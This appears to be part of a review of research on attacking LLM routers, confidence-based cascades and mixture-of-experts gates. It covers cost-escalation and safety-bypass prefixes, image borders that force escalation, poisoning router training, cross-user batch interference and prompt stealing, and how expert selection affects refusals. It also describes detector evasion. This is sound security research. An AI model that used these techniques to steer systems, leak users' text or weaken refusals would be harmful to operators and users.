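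OpenRouter normally sent 96 percent of the questions to a Llama model and 4 percent to GPT-4o. Nine of the 40 prefixes made it send every question to GPT-4o, which raised the cost more than eightfold, and the other 31 had no effect. An attacker who can see which model answered would still need only four or five tries, on average, to find a prefix that works.

NotDiamond was the hardest router to push. It already sent 82 percent of the questions to the strong model, and the prefixes moved 15 to 21 percent of the others up, which adds about 3 or 4 percentage points to the strong model's share. The prefixes also moved 1 to 3 percent of questions down, which subtracts 1 to 2.5 points if that figure is a share of the questions that would have gone to the strong model. The net effect on the bill would have been very small. With a different strong model, NotDiamond sent only 54 percent of the questions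 to that model without the prefixes, and the prefixes still moved no more than 16 percent of the rest.

A fourth service, Martian, appeared to send everything to the same model whatever the settings, so the researchers left it out. All of these services may have changed since then.

### What steering costs the operator

Suppose a query costs 20 units on the strong model and 1 unit on the weak one, and that a share f of the queries normally goes to the strong model. The average cost per query is

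20f + (1 − f) = 1 + 19f.

If an attacker forces all traffic to the strong model, the average cost becomes 20, so the bill grows by a factor of 20/(1 + 19f), where f is the fraction of queries that went to the strong model before the attack. That factor is 20/10.5, or about 1.9, when f is one half, and 20/2.9, or about 6.9, when f is one tenth.

| Share normally sent to the strong model | Average cost per query | Bill if all traffic is steered | Bill if a tenth of traffic is steered |
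|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.5 | × 1.9 | × 1.1 |
| 20% | 4.8 | × 4.2 | × 1.3 |
| 10% | 2.9 | × 6.9 | × 1.6 |
| 5% | 1.95 | × 10.3 | × 1.9 |

If an attacker steers every query to the strong model, the bill rises by the same factor by which the router had cut it, so an attacker can raise the bill more when the router saves more. The factor can't exceed 1/f, where f is the share of queries the router normally sends to the strong model, however large the price gap between the models. An operator who normally sends half of the queries to the strong model can at worst see the bill double.

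Real price gaps can be wider than 20 to 1. Ong and colleagues estimated $24.70 per million tokens for GPT-4 and $0.24 for Mixtral 8x7B. On open-ended questions, their best router scored 95 percent as high as GPT-4 while sending it only 13.4 percent of the questions. At those prices, forcing the rest to GPT-4 would multiply the cost by about seven. The commercial results fit this pattern, since the bill rose much more on OpenRouter, which had rarely used its expensive model, than on Unify.

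The same calculation applies to the badly chosen threshold. An operator who planned to send 50 percent of queries to the more expensive model but ended up sending 98 percent would pay 19.6 units per query instead of 10.5, or nearly 1.9 times as much. That is almost as expensive as a complete attack, and the operator couldn't tell from the bill alone which of the two had happened.

### Steering down is harder

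An attacker may want higher costs, worse answers or weaker safeguards, which Zhang and colleagues call cost escalation, quality hijacking and safety bypass. The first requires steering questions to a stronger model, and the other two require steering them to a weaker one. Zhang and colleagues tested the same four routers with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one, again with half of the questions going to each model.

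The table shows the share of maths problems that changed model in the intended direction for each attacker. One attacker could read the router's score, while the other used a language model's summary of what high-scoring or low-scoring questions have in common.

| Router | Up, score visible | Up, from a summary | Down, score visible | Down, from a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 89.6% | 79.4% | 71.4% | 17.8% |
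| Matrix factorisation | 99.2% | 62.8% | 94.8% | 77.4% |
| BERT | 98.6% | 90.4% | 74.2% | 38.8% |
| LLM scorer | 85.8% | 41.0% | 10.4% | 29.8% |

The second attacker in Zhang and colleagues' experiment chose the example questions with the help of the four routers under test, so it was not fully "box-free", their term for an attacker who knows nothing about the router. A real outsider would probably do worse.

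Steering questions to the stronger model worked better than steering them to the weaker one in nearly every comparison. Zhang and colleagues think this is because any added text makes a question look more complex, especially if the text contains rare words. An attacker who wants a lower score has to overcome that effect, and attacks on the LLM scorer sometimes failed to. When Shafran and colleagues designed prefixes to lower this router's score, 21 to 55 percent of the questions that would have gone to the weak model went to the strong one instead.

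Matrix factorisation is the exception. It was the hardest of the four routers to steer up on the multiple-choice questions, but the easiest to steer down on every set. When the attacker could see the router's score, the system's accuracy on the maths problems fell from 38 percent to about 15 percent, close to the weak model's accuracy on its own. An operator therefore can't rank these routers from safe to unsafe without deciding which direction matters more. In the safety-bypass tests, steering raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded on some routers and made little difference on others.

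Studies disagree about how robust the similarity router is. Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router*, found that routers without training, of which it is the main example, were the most robust. Shafran and colleagues moved at least 90 percent of its questions to the stronger model. The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. One of the measures that Zhang and colleagues took from Lin and colleagues is the average change in score. On the maths problems, the prefixes raised the similarity router's score by only 1.6 percentage points, compared with 86.8 for matrix factorisation. But because the similarity router's scores lie so close together, that rise carried 89.6 percent of the questions over the threshold.

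Lin and colleagues also studied an attack on the router's training. These routers learn from public votes, so someone could cast dishonest votes that let a chosen phrase steer the router later. This worked up to 97.9 percent of the time on routers built from deep neural networks. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* describes a similar danger in retraining a router on its own past decisions, because an attacker who submits enough queries may be able to bias the next version.

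### Can an operator detect the prefix?

The nonsense prefixes look odd, so a defender could try filtering questions by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Shafran and colleagues found that a perplexity limit caught 97 percent of the altered maths questions in one test while flagging 3 percent of the ordinary ones. They then repeated the search, this time also favouring prefixes with normal perplexity. At the same limit, the filter caught none of the questions with the new prefix. The change made the attack less effective, but upgrade rates still ranged from 51 to 100 percent.

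Even when Zhang and colleagues let all four routers vote on each question, the prefixes succeeded at least 99 percent of the time. Prompt-Guard, an existing filter for malicious prompts, stopped most of the attacks but also flagged nearly all the honest questions.

The paper's detector, RerouteGuard, is trained on pairs of questions that are both unaltered, both altered, or one of each. It compares each new question with four unaltered ones, which takes about 9 milliseconds, and blocks it if most of the comparisons suggest that it doesn't belong with them. RerouteGuard detected over 99 percent of the altered questions. The paper's introduction puts the average false positive rate below 2.5 percent, but its conclusion gives "less than 4%".

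Even the lower figure would be noticeable. If one query in a hundred were an attack, the detector would block about two and a half times as many legitimate questions as attacks. Hard questions may be blocked most often. On a separate set of more than 11,000 complex questions, the detector's accuracy was 96 percent. If all of those questions were legitimate, it blocked about one in 25 of the questions that most needed the strong model.

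These error rates depend heavily on the method of comparing pairs. A simpler version that judged each question alone did well on open-ended questions, which resembled its training data, but flagged more than 85 percent of the legitimate multiple-choice and maths questions. So a filter can fail in the same way as a threshold when the traffic changes.

Zhang and colleagues tested RerouteGuard against attackers who knew about it. Attackers who could see only the router's and the detector's scores, and who tried to fool both, never succeeded. Those with full access to the detector's internals succeeded between 26 and 32 percent of the time, compared with at least 86 percent without the detector. These attackers used a single fixed balance between fooling the router and evading the detector, so attackers who tried other balances might do better. The detector was also trained on prefixes from the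 same three attack methods used in the main tests, so its detection rate there shows that it recognises new examples of familiar attacks, but not whether it would catch a new kind.

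## Are cascades that judge a first answer harder to steer?

In the experiments so far, cascades were about as easy to steer as routers, and easier in one direction. A router estimates how hard a question is before any model has tried it, while a cascade waits for the weak model's answer. The answer gives the cascade more evidence, but it comes from the weakest model in the system, and an attacker who can disturb that model can disturb the decision too.

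### The rule and its confidence signals

Let c be a confidence score for the weak model's answer. If c is at least the threshold τ, the cascade returns that answer. Otherwise, it calls the strong model and returns the strong model's answer. As with a router, the operator usually sets τ so that a chosen share of ordinary questions goes to the strong model.

Liu and colleagues tested three of the several ways to compute c from the weak model's own output. Suppose the model answers a multiple-choice question with three tokens and gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The first token is the letter of the option it chose.

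- The answer probability uses only the letter, so c = 0.9.
- Inverse perplexity is the geometric mean of all the token probabilities, so c = (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/3), or about 0.71.
- Agreement between samples requires asking the same question several times. If two of the answers are "a red car" and "a blue car", they share two of the four different words, which gives an overlap of 0.5.

With τ = 0.8, the system would keep this answer if it used the first signal and escalate it if it used the second, so each signal needs its own threshold. An operator can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or have a separate small model judge the answer. Sun and colleagues call the separate judge the mainstream design.

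These signals are only rough guides to whether an answer is right. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, measured how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong one when one of each is drawn at random. Guessing would give 50 percent. The results for seven confidence scores ranged from 63 to 80 percent, so even without an attacker, each score ranked at least one pair in five incorrectly.

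The threshold also depends on the traffic, as it does for routers. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) set thresholds to catch a chosen share of a model's wrong answers, then measured the share caught on new questions. For Llama 3 8B on trivia questions, thresholds on the model's stated confidence missed the target by an average of 17 percentage points when set using other trivia questions, and 28 points when set using maths problems. Thresholds on semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between sampled answers, missed by about 4 and 7 points respectively.

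### An image border that lowers confidence

Liu and colleagues designed Forced Deferral, an attack for a user who wants the strong model's answers at the weak model's price. The attack has to lower the weak model's confidence while leaving the question clear enough for the strong model to answer. It therefore shrinks the user's picture slightly and surrounds it with a patterned border, which takes up about 14 percent of the image. The attacker computes the border once and can then put it around any picture.

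The border makes the weak model less certain of each next token while roughly preserving which tokens it prefers. Most confidence signals depend on that certainty, so the attacker doesn't need to know which signal the operator uses or where the threshold is. The table shows the average scores on MMMU, a set of university-level questions about images, for two small models.

| Weak model | Confidence signal | Without the border | With the border |
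|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Answer probability | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Gemma | Inverse perplexity | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Gemma | Agreement between samples | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Qwen | Answer probability | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Qwen | Inverse perplexity | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Qwen | Agreement between samples | 0.48 | 0.24 |

The fall in agreement is larger than the scores show, because the formula also compares each of the five sampled answers with itself, which keeps the score from going below 0.2. Without those comparisons, the average overlap between Qwen's answers fell from 0.35 to 0.05, leaving them with almost no words in common.

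The border sent nearly every question to the strong model at most threshold settings, including those meant to escalate only a small share. Blurring the image made almost no difference. A written instruction to look for a counterargument to the model's first choice had a moderate effect.

The user also got more accurate answers. In cascades set to escalate 10 percent of questions, the border raised accuracy on MMMU from 40 to 55 percent with the Gemma models and from 42 to 60 percent with the Qwen models. On MMBench, a more general set of image questions, the Gemma cascade's accuracy rose from 74 to 90 percent, though that test had only 117 questions.

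A cascade's bill can rise further than a router's. At the earlier prices of 20 units for the strong model and 1 for the weak one, a cascade costs 1 + 20f per question, where f is the share it escalates, because the operator always pays for the weak model first. If f rises from 10 percent to 100 percent, the cost rises sevenfold, from 3 units to 21, which is slightly more than the 20 units the operator would pay to use the strong model alone.

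A border computed on MMBench questions also rerouted almost all questions from two other sets. Liu and colleagues then replaced the strong model with one from the other family, and accuracy mostly stayed above that of the unattacked cascade. But forcing an escalation helps the user only if the strong model is better at the task. The exception was a Qwen cascade on school science questions, which scored 87.6 percent with the border and Gemma as its strong model, against 88.4 percent without an attack.

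These tests between families kept the same weak model, and the attacker could read its token probabilities while computing the border. Such access is realistic if the operator uses a small model that anyone can download. The tests don't show whether a border would work on a weak model that the attacker can't inspect.

Of the simple image-processing defences, JPEG compression reduced the rerouting most, but the cascade still escalated far more than it should have. Added noise helped only when the operator had planned few escalations, and reducing the number of colours hardly helped.

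### Changing confidence with text

The confidence a model states in words is also easy to change. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) made small changes to prompts, such as typos and synonyms, meant to preserve their meaning. These attacks lowered average stated confidence by up to 30 percent, and most of the common defences they tried either failed or made things worse.

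The attacks often changed the answer too, and in some tests they changed every answer that was originally correct. This matters less to someone attacking a cascade, because the strong model replaces the weak model's answer after an escalation. Obadinma and Zhu also found that attacks on the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, were more effective than attacks on the question. Someone who tampered with those instructions could lower the confidence score for every user of the service.

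An attacker who wants to avoid escalation needs the weak model to seem sure of a wrong answer. When Bakman and colleagues preceded each question with an instruction to be confident, many of the 19 methods they tested became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Methods based on agreement between samples held up better than the rest.

That seems to conflict with the image experiments, where the border roughly halved agreement, but the attacks were very different. Bakman and colleagues used one general instruction for all questions, while Liu and colleagues optimised thousands of pixels using the weak model's probabilities. Checking whether samples agree probably gives some protection against casual steering, but much less against an attacker who can study the weak model.

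### Attacking the answer and the judge together

Sun and colleagues studied cascades in which a separate small model judges the answer. Their attacker adds a short string of words after the question. Across nine datasets, 12 language models and 33 cascade configurations, they report that accuracy fell by up to 84.6 percent and token cost rose by up to 148.9 percent. Both figures are relative changes, and they come from different tests.

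Their analysis explains how a cascade can lose so much accuracy. In a cascade of two models, the error rate exceeds that of the strong model alone by

(share of questions the weak model settles) × (weak model's error rate − strong model's error rate on those questions).

Suppose the weak model settles half of the questions and gets 10 percent of them wrong, while the strong model would have got 6 percent of the same questions wrong. The cascade's overall error rate is then 2 percentage points higher than the strong model's. If an attack raises the share of questions the weak model settles to 80 percent, and the error rates on those questions to 90 percent for the weak model and 30 percent for the strong one, the difference becomes 48 points.

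An attack on the weak model alone produces more wrong answers, but a working judge escalates many of them to the strong model, which corrects them. If only the judge is attacked, it accepts answers it should have escalated, but the weak model still gets many questions right. The joint attack produces wrong answers and gets the judge to accept them. Words chosen to influence the judge sometimes accidentally correct the weak model's answer, so Sun and colleagues designed their search to favor words that leave the mistake in place.

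In one task, the cascade had to tell from a news headline which way the gold price was moving. It was right 78 percent of the time without an attack, 69 percent when the attack targeted only the weak model, 46.5 percent when the attack targeted only the judge, and 23 percent when the attack targeted both. In a similar run on that cascade, the share of the judge's decisions that were correct (accepting right answers and escalating wrong ones) fell from 86.5 to 18 percent, which is worse than choosing at random.

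The attacker can aim for low accuracy or high token cost. The table gives results for six ordinary tasks on two-model cascades, with each attack at its most extreme setting. Token cost is a standardised measure that gives more weight to larger models.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after attack on accuracy | Cost before | Cost after attack on cost | Cost of strong model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
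| Gold headlines | 78.0% | 23.0% | 13.4 | 22.5 | 25.2 |
| Factual questions | 61.5% | 16.5% | 9.7 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Sorting news by topic | 91.5% | 25.5% | 63.6 | 104.4 | 112.6 |
| Arithmetic problems | 75.0% | 25.5% | 54.2 | 84.2 | 92.7 |
| Sentences from given words | 93.0% | 52.5% | 36.8 | 87.6 | 96.1 |
| Reading comprehension | 84.0% | 16.0% | 102.4 | 254.9 | 277.2 |

Across all nine tests of this kind, the median fall in accuracy was 71 percent and the median rise in cost was 55 percent. The largest rise in cost was in the reading comprehension test in the table. The largest fall in accuracy was in a three-model cascade on the same task, from 81 to 12.5 percent. The median fall in accuracy was therefore close to the largest, while the median rise in cost was little more than a third of the largest.

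An attacker can't maximize both the loss of accuracy and the increase in cost at once. The attack that lowered accuracy most on the gold headlines also lowered the cost from 13.4 to 7.3, because more questions stopped at the weak model. A compromise setting lowered accuracy to 43.5 percent and raised the cost by 19 percent.

Much of the record rise in cost didn't need a clever attack, since adding random words raised the cost by 110 percent in the same reading comprehension test. Routers showed the same weakness.

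In all nine tests, the attacked cascade still cost 4 to 11 percent less than sending everything to the strong model. But the operator kept very little of the saving and got worse answers. On the gold headlines, accuracy under the attack on cost was 63 percent, compared with 76 percent for the strong model without an attack.

Sun and colleagues also argue that a cascade is inherently more error-prone than its strongest model. This follows if the strong model is more accurate than the weak one on the questions the weak one settles, which is usually but not always true. Without an attack, the gold headline cascade was right slightly more often than its strong model (78 percent against 76 percent).

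### What an outsider can do

In the main attacks, the attacker had full access to the cascade and used the correct answer to each question when searching for strings. To imitate an attacker without that access, Sun and colleagues tried strings made for one cascade, unchanged, on others. Accuracy fell by 36 to 55 percent on cascades of open models in which at least two of the three components differed from those in the original cascade.

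The strings also worked, though less well, on cascades that the researchers assembled from commercial models, where accuracy fell by 17 to 25 percent. For example, a cascade of Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 91 to 75.5 percent. These strings were designed to lower accuracy, and the cost of running the cascades fell by 10 to 45 percent. The paper's discussion mentions increased costs for commercial models, but its results show none, so they are evidence only that an outsider could make the answers less accurate.

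Filters for strange-looking text gave partial protection. On the gold headlines, three filters raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 23 percent to between 41.5 and 50 percent. The most effective filter, at its strictest setting, stopped about four in five attacks but also interfered with 45.5 percent of harmless questions.

### Does a third model repay the added exposure?

Each extra stage gives an attacker another decision to influence, so it should bring a clear benefit. Bouchard tested cascades drawn from a pool of eight models, using five benchmarks and nine ways of scoring confidence. Cascades of two models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. Allowing three, four or five models brought no further improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest average gain was 0.43 points.

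Longer cascades often looked better on the questions used to design them. On one benchmark, when three-model cascades were allowed, the search chose them for 89 percent of the budgets. Most of these gains disappeared on new questions.

A low confidence score can mean that the current model has made a mistake, in which case another model may do better. It can also mean that the question is hard for every model, and then escalating often produces another wrong answer. Bouchard simulated scores that reflected only the current model's mistakes and ranked right answers above wrong ones 90 percent of the time. With these scores, a third model added 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks. The gains disappeared when the scores also reflected difficulty that the models shared, even though these scores predicted the current model's mistakes equally well.

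There is less evidence on how much more vulnerable a third model makes a cascade. In tests by Sun and colleagues, three-model cascades under the attack on accuracy were about 4 points less accurate than two-model ones, on both news sorting and reading comprehension. The cascades also used different judges, so the extra stage may not be the cause. It is clearer that the second decision is a good target for an attacker who wants to raise costs. In a three-model cascade for sorting news, attacking the first decision raised the cost by 48 percent, while attacking the second raised it by 102 percent.

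An operator using ordinary confidence scores therefore has little reason to add a third model. Bouchard's results are averages over many budgets, so a longer cascade could still be better at a particular budget. The results also exclude scores that need extra model calls, such as agreement between samples.

### Cascades and routers compared

Nobody seems to have tested a router and a cascade against the same attacker. Separate results suggest that both are easy to steer to the strong model. Forced Deferral made cascades escalate nearly every question, and the nonsense prefixes did almost as well on open routers. The cascade attack needed the weak model's token probabilities, whereas prefixes made on open routers also affected some commercial ones. A cascade with a private weak model may therefore be harder for an outsider to steer to the strong model.

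Cascades look worse than routers when an attacker steers toward the weak model. Attackers had more trouble steering routers toward the weak model than toward the strong one, but the joint attack got a cascade's judge to accept the weak model's wrong answers in most of the tests. Waiting for a first answer therefore gives little protection to an operator who worries mainly about attackers spoiling a victim's answers.

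Routers may also be easier to harden. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, studied a rule that assigns each case to a model or a human expert by looking only at the input, much as a router does. One attacker they consider steers extra cases to a partner among the experts, such as a specialist doctor paid per case. Their defence, SARD, trains the rule against the worst small change to each input. Its mathematical guarantees cover numerical changes up to a fixed size, which doesn't describe added words very well. In a cascade, the training would also have to allow for every way the changed input could alter the weak model's answer.

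## What do mixture-of-experts models show about switching inside one model?

Routers and cascades choose between whole models, but many language models also switch internally, sending each piece of text through only a few of their subnetworks. A protection located in certain subnetworks works only when the model selects them. In some implementations, one user's text can affect which subnetworks process another user's text.

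### How the gate chooses

A language model is a stack of layers. In an ordinary, or dense, model, each layer has one large network that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer has several such networks, called experts, and a gate that picks among them. (Researchers often call the gate a router.) For each token, the layer does the following:

1. The gate computes a score for every expert from the list of numbers that represents the token at that point.
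2. A formula turns the scores into weights that usually add up to 1. Expert i gets e^(s_i) divided by the sum of e^(s_j) over all experts, where s is the score.
3. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest weights.
4. It multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds the results.

If the layer selects experts A and B with weights of 0.6 and 0.3, its output is 0.6 × A(x) + 0.3 × B(x). Some models rescale the weights of the selected experts to add up to 1, which here gives about 0.67 and 0.33. Some also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of which experts the gate selects.

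Mixtral 8x7B, the weak model in several of the router experiments, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. It therefore uses only 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters at a time (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024, *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*). Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 such layers, each with 128 experts, and uses eight per layer for each token. For a request of 1,000 tokens, its gates select experts 48,000 times, whereas a router selects a model once.

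Each selection is a hard switch. Suppose a gate picks one of two experts, and A scores 2.0 while B scores 1.9, so A runs. If a small change in the text raises B's score by 0.11, to 2.01, B runs instead. B's weight rises only from 47.5 to 50.2 percent, but A's contribution disappears completely. To run, an expert has to outscore the lowest-scoring expert that would otherwise run, so the threshold changes with every token rather than staying fixed at τ.

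Picking several experts makes the switch less abrupt, because a small change usually replaces only the last one chosen. But in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) found that the top expert in GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that picks four of 32 experts, has only about 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. Replacing the fourth expert therefore replaces nearly a quarter of the experts' combined output.

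### When an expert runs out of places

Servers process many users' requests together, in batches. If most tokens in a batch prefer the same expert, the others sit idle while it works through them. Some implementations therefore limit how many tokens an expert can take. Hayes and colleagues give the usual formula:

places per expert = k × C × (tokens in the batch) / (number of experts).

C is a margin that the operator chooses. At C = 1 there are just enough places if the tokens spread out evenly.

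Suppose two requests of two tokens each reach a layer with two experts, one expert per token and C = 1. Each expert then has 1 × 1 × 4/2 = 2 places. If the router picks expert A for all four tokens and the layer fills the places in order, the first request's tokens take both of A's places. The second request's tokens skip the expert and continue to the next layer, or in some designs go to B. If the router had picked B for the first request, A would have had room for the second request's tokens. The model therefore processes the same text from the second user differently depending on the first user's request.

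Hayes and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker could exploit this, in what they called a toy setting. The victim asked Mixtral for the sum of 1 and 1. The attacker wrote the other seven requests in the batch, placed the victim's last, and could keep trying new combinations while watching the model's output probabilities. Eventually one of the victim's tokens lost its place in an expert's buffer, and the most likely answer changed from 2 to 1. The model was not very sure even before the attack, giving "2" a probability of 26 percent and "1" about 20 percent.

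By default, Mixtral does not limit how many tokens in a batch each expert can take, so the researchers had to add a limit, which they set at 38 tokens per expert for a batch of 96. The attack failed once each expert had room for half of the batch. It also failed when the researchers shuffled the order of the requests or picked experts partly at random, but only removing the limit rules the attack out.

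Later that year, *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed that the same kind of interference can be used to read another user's text. The attack targets a design in which each expert takes its top-ranked tokens from the whole batch. An attacker's tokens then compete with the victim's, and the attacker can learn something about the victim's tokens from the outcome. The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words.

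The conditions strongly favoured the attacker. Yona and colleagues attacked the first two layers of Mixtral, which they had altered to use this design. The attacker had a copy of the model, controlled the order of the batch and could share a batch with the same secret repeatedly. The guesses covered only lowercase letters and the space. The researchers considered the attack infeasible against real systems.

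### Do current systems meet those conditions?

Ordinary serving software for open models mostly doesn't seem to make one user's output depend on other users' requests. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating private synthetic data, recommends an implementation called MegaBlocks because it removes this dependence by not limiting how many tokens each expert can take. In *SafeStart* (2026), Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues worked with vLLM, a widely used serving program, and attribute dependence on other requests to a newer group of speed-up methods, which choose experts for the batch as a whole.

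Those newer methods could bring the old problem back. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes limiting how many tokens each expert accepts while a model is serving users, and reports that dropping 12 percent of overloaded tokens made Mixtral 85 percent faster. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) lets tokens use extra experts that the server has already loaded for other tokens in the batch. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) warns that choosing experts across different users' inputs risks leaking information, so it lets tokens compete for experts only with others in the same text. An attacker would still have to get an input into the right batch, and none of these proposals makes that easier. Closed commercial services may work differently.

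Such interference can also occur in dense models, though Yona and colleagues thought this was essentially impossible. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested fast, low-precision ways of multiplying matrices, in which rounding errors let one request affect another. With one such method running in SGLang, another serving program, replacing the neighbouring request's text changed the first request's output probabilities in all 112 comparisons for each of two dense models. It changed the words of the answer in 79 comparisons for one model and 86 for the other. SGLang's standard low-precision method showed no interference.

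Near-ties between experts might make a model more sensitive to such small disturbances, but there is little evidence for this. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared the answers that models gave to the same prompt in different batches. One dense model always gave the same answer, and another gave two different ones. Among the mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave two and GPT-OSS-20B gave between three and four. The models also differed in size and family, and the tests didn't record which experts ran.

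### Does refusal depend on the gate or on the experts?

Several studies have found that a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests can depend heavily on a few experts. In *SAFEx* (2025), disabling 12 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered the refusal rate by 22 percent. Researchers disagree about why. The gate might send harmful requests to experts that specialise in refusing, or it might choose experts by topic, and those experts might have learned to refuse harmful requests on their subject.

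The best evidence for the gate comes from Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*. They gave OLMoE, a small open model, ordinary safety training, which adjusts all its parameters. Then they made the trained model use the original model's gate choices while it read each prompt. If the training had repaired the experts, the substitution should have made little difference.

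They did the same with their own training method, RASA. It first retrains the experts that successful jailbreaks use most. The gate is held fixed during this step so that the model can't meet the training goal by avoiding those experts. RASA then trains the gate to treat a disguised harmful request like the plain version. The table shows how often the model responded harmlessly to three kinds of jailbreak.

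| Jailbreak | Original model | Ordinary safety training | Ordinary training, original gate choices | RASA | RASA, original gate choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| B | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| C | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

Restoring the old gate choices removed between half and three quarters of the gains from ordinary training. Much of the apparent improvement had come from sending harmful requests to different experts, while the experts that had caused the trouble changed little.

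Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RASET*, argue that refusal depends on the experts' weights. They compared a model's gate choices when it refused a harmful request with its choices when they made it continue with a compliant answer. They also told models to refuse harmless requests, and compared harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic. In each test, the gate's choices changed much less than they did between topics. On this evidence, the gate mainly selects which subject specialists process a request, and the refusal happens inside them.

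The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues studied models as their developers had released them, while Liang and colleagues studied the effects of further safety training. A gate that initially routes by topic can still learn to avoid troublesome experts if that is the easiest way to satisfy the training objective.

Results from Marbut and colleagues complicate both accounts. They weakened refusals in three models by altering internal signals, and compared changing a whole layer with changing one expert's output. Changing a single expert gave on average 78 percent of the whole-layer effect when they could choose freely where to intervene, but only 54 percent at the place that worked best for the whole layer, so some of the refusal signal evidently bypasses the experts. Experts that the gate selected either more often or less often for harmful prompts were significantly better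 targets than random ones in only one of the three models, which makes gate statistics a poor guide to where refusal is located.

### Running fewer experts to save time

An operator can weaken refusals by accident. Running fewer experts per token makes a model faster, and in vLLM it takes a one-line change to the settings. Potraghloo and colleagues tried this on nine models, keeping about two thirds of the experts that the gate normally selects. They then sent harmful requests inside a published jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse.

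Harmful answers became significantly more common on three of the nine models, while two others became safer. The share of requests that got harmful answers rose from 46.6 to 65 percent on Qwen1.5-MoE, by 9.5 percentage points on OLMoE, and by 6.6 points on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than two points, so an operator who checked only accuracy would probably have missed the problem. Human reviewers who counted only clearly harmful answers found a smaller rise on Qwen1.5-MoE, of 13.6 points.

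The loss of specialist experts explains only part of this. When a model doesn't rescale its weights, dropping experts also shrinks the experts' total contribution to the output. All five models that don't rescale answered significantly more harmful requests at some reduced number of experts. Only one of the four models that rescale did so, and only after losing six of its eight experts, when its accuracy also collapsed. On the three affected models, shrinking the contribution while keeping every expert was enough to weaken refusals.

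Running fewer experts did most of its damage while the model read the prompt and wrote its first few tokens. SafeStart, the proposed fix, runs the full set of experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, then switches to the smaller set. On 889 new requests, the rate of harmful answers was 5.8 to 21.4 points higher in the reduced models than in the originals, and SafeStart cut that gap to between 0.6 and 2.6 points. It kept at least 85 percent of the gain in writing speed when the server handled 8 or 32 requests at once. SafeStart helps much less against jailbreaks that delay the model's decision to comply until after the protected opening.

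### Putting protection where the gate can't avoid it

*MESA* (2026) calls the concentration of safety behaviour in a few experts "safety sparsity" and trains a model to spread that behaviour across more of them. The model's safety then depends less on any single routing decision.

*SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) uses the shared experts instead. These run on every token, so an attacker can't avoid them by influencing the gate. The training adjusts at most 0.25 percent of a model's parameters. It reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 60 percent and lowered average scores on five ability tests by at most 1.4 percent. Combined with a defence that protects the gate, it brought the success rate down to 4.8 percent, less than a fifth of the rate with the gate defence alone. The method can't be used on OLMoE, GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-30B-A3B, which have no shared experts.

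RASA keeps the protection in selected experts but makes it much less dependent on the gate. In a test of one attack on one model, OLMoE, inputs designed to exploit the gate succeeded 85 percent of the time against the original model, 60 percent after ordinary safety training and 12 percent after RASA. RASA also raised the share of harmless requests that Qwen3 refused from 5 to 24 percent when the training covered all three jailbreaks. Training against a single jailbreak transferred poorly to the other two, on which Qwen3 responded harmlessly between 0 and 50 percent of the time.

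### How far the comparison with whole models goes

If only some branches have a protection, it is only as reliable as the choice of branch. This is true whether the branches are experts or whole models, and it is one reason to give every mode some minimum protection. The experiments with the original gate choices also suggest that operators could test a system by forcing requests down the path they would have taken before a safety update and checking whether the system still refuses.

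But experts don't act as small models with their own policies, because the model blends their outputs, chooses experts again at every layer and passes all tokens through the same attention networks, which relate the words of a text to one another. Marbut and colleagues found that safety instructions in the system prompt seemed to shift more of the refusal outside the experts. They changed the output of either one expert or all the experts in a layer, at the place that worked best for the whole layer. These changes had on average 76 percent of the full effect without safety instructions and 46 percent with them. An attacker who changes a few gate choices therefore usually leaves much of the protection in place.

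Switching between whole models can remove far more refusal behavior than switching experts inside one model. In the *RerouteGuard* experiments, the weaker model was much worse at refusing. Whole models are also easier to supervise, because an operator can set a policy for which model runs, while nobody can yet say which experts should process a given token.

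## Can an outsider trip the restrictive mode on purpose?

An outsider can trip the restrictive mode on purpose if they can place text where the system will read it. The attacker wants the safeguard to trigger on another person's legitimate work, rather than to get a forbidden answer.

Protesters in San Francisco did much the same to driverless taxis in 2023. They triggered the cars' safety response without breaking into any software, by putting traffic cones on the bonnets, and the cars stood still until somebody took the cones off.

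An attacker who trips the restrictive mode does more damage if the restrictions spread to other users or last a long time. Under OpenAI's rules, for example, a whole organisation can lose access because of one person's flagged requests.

### Weapons text in malware

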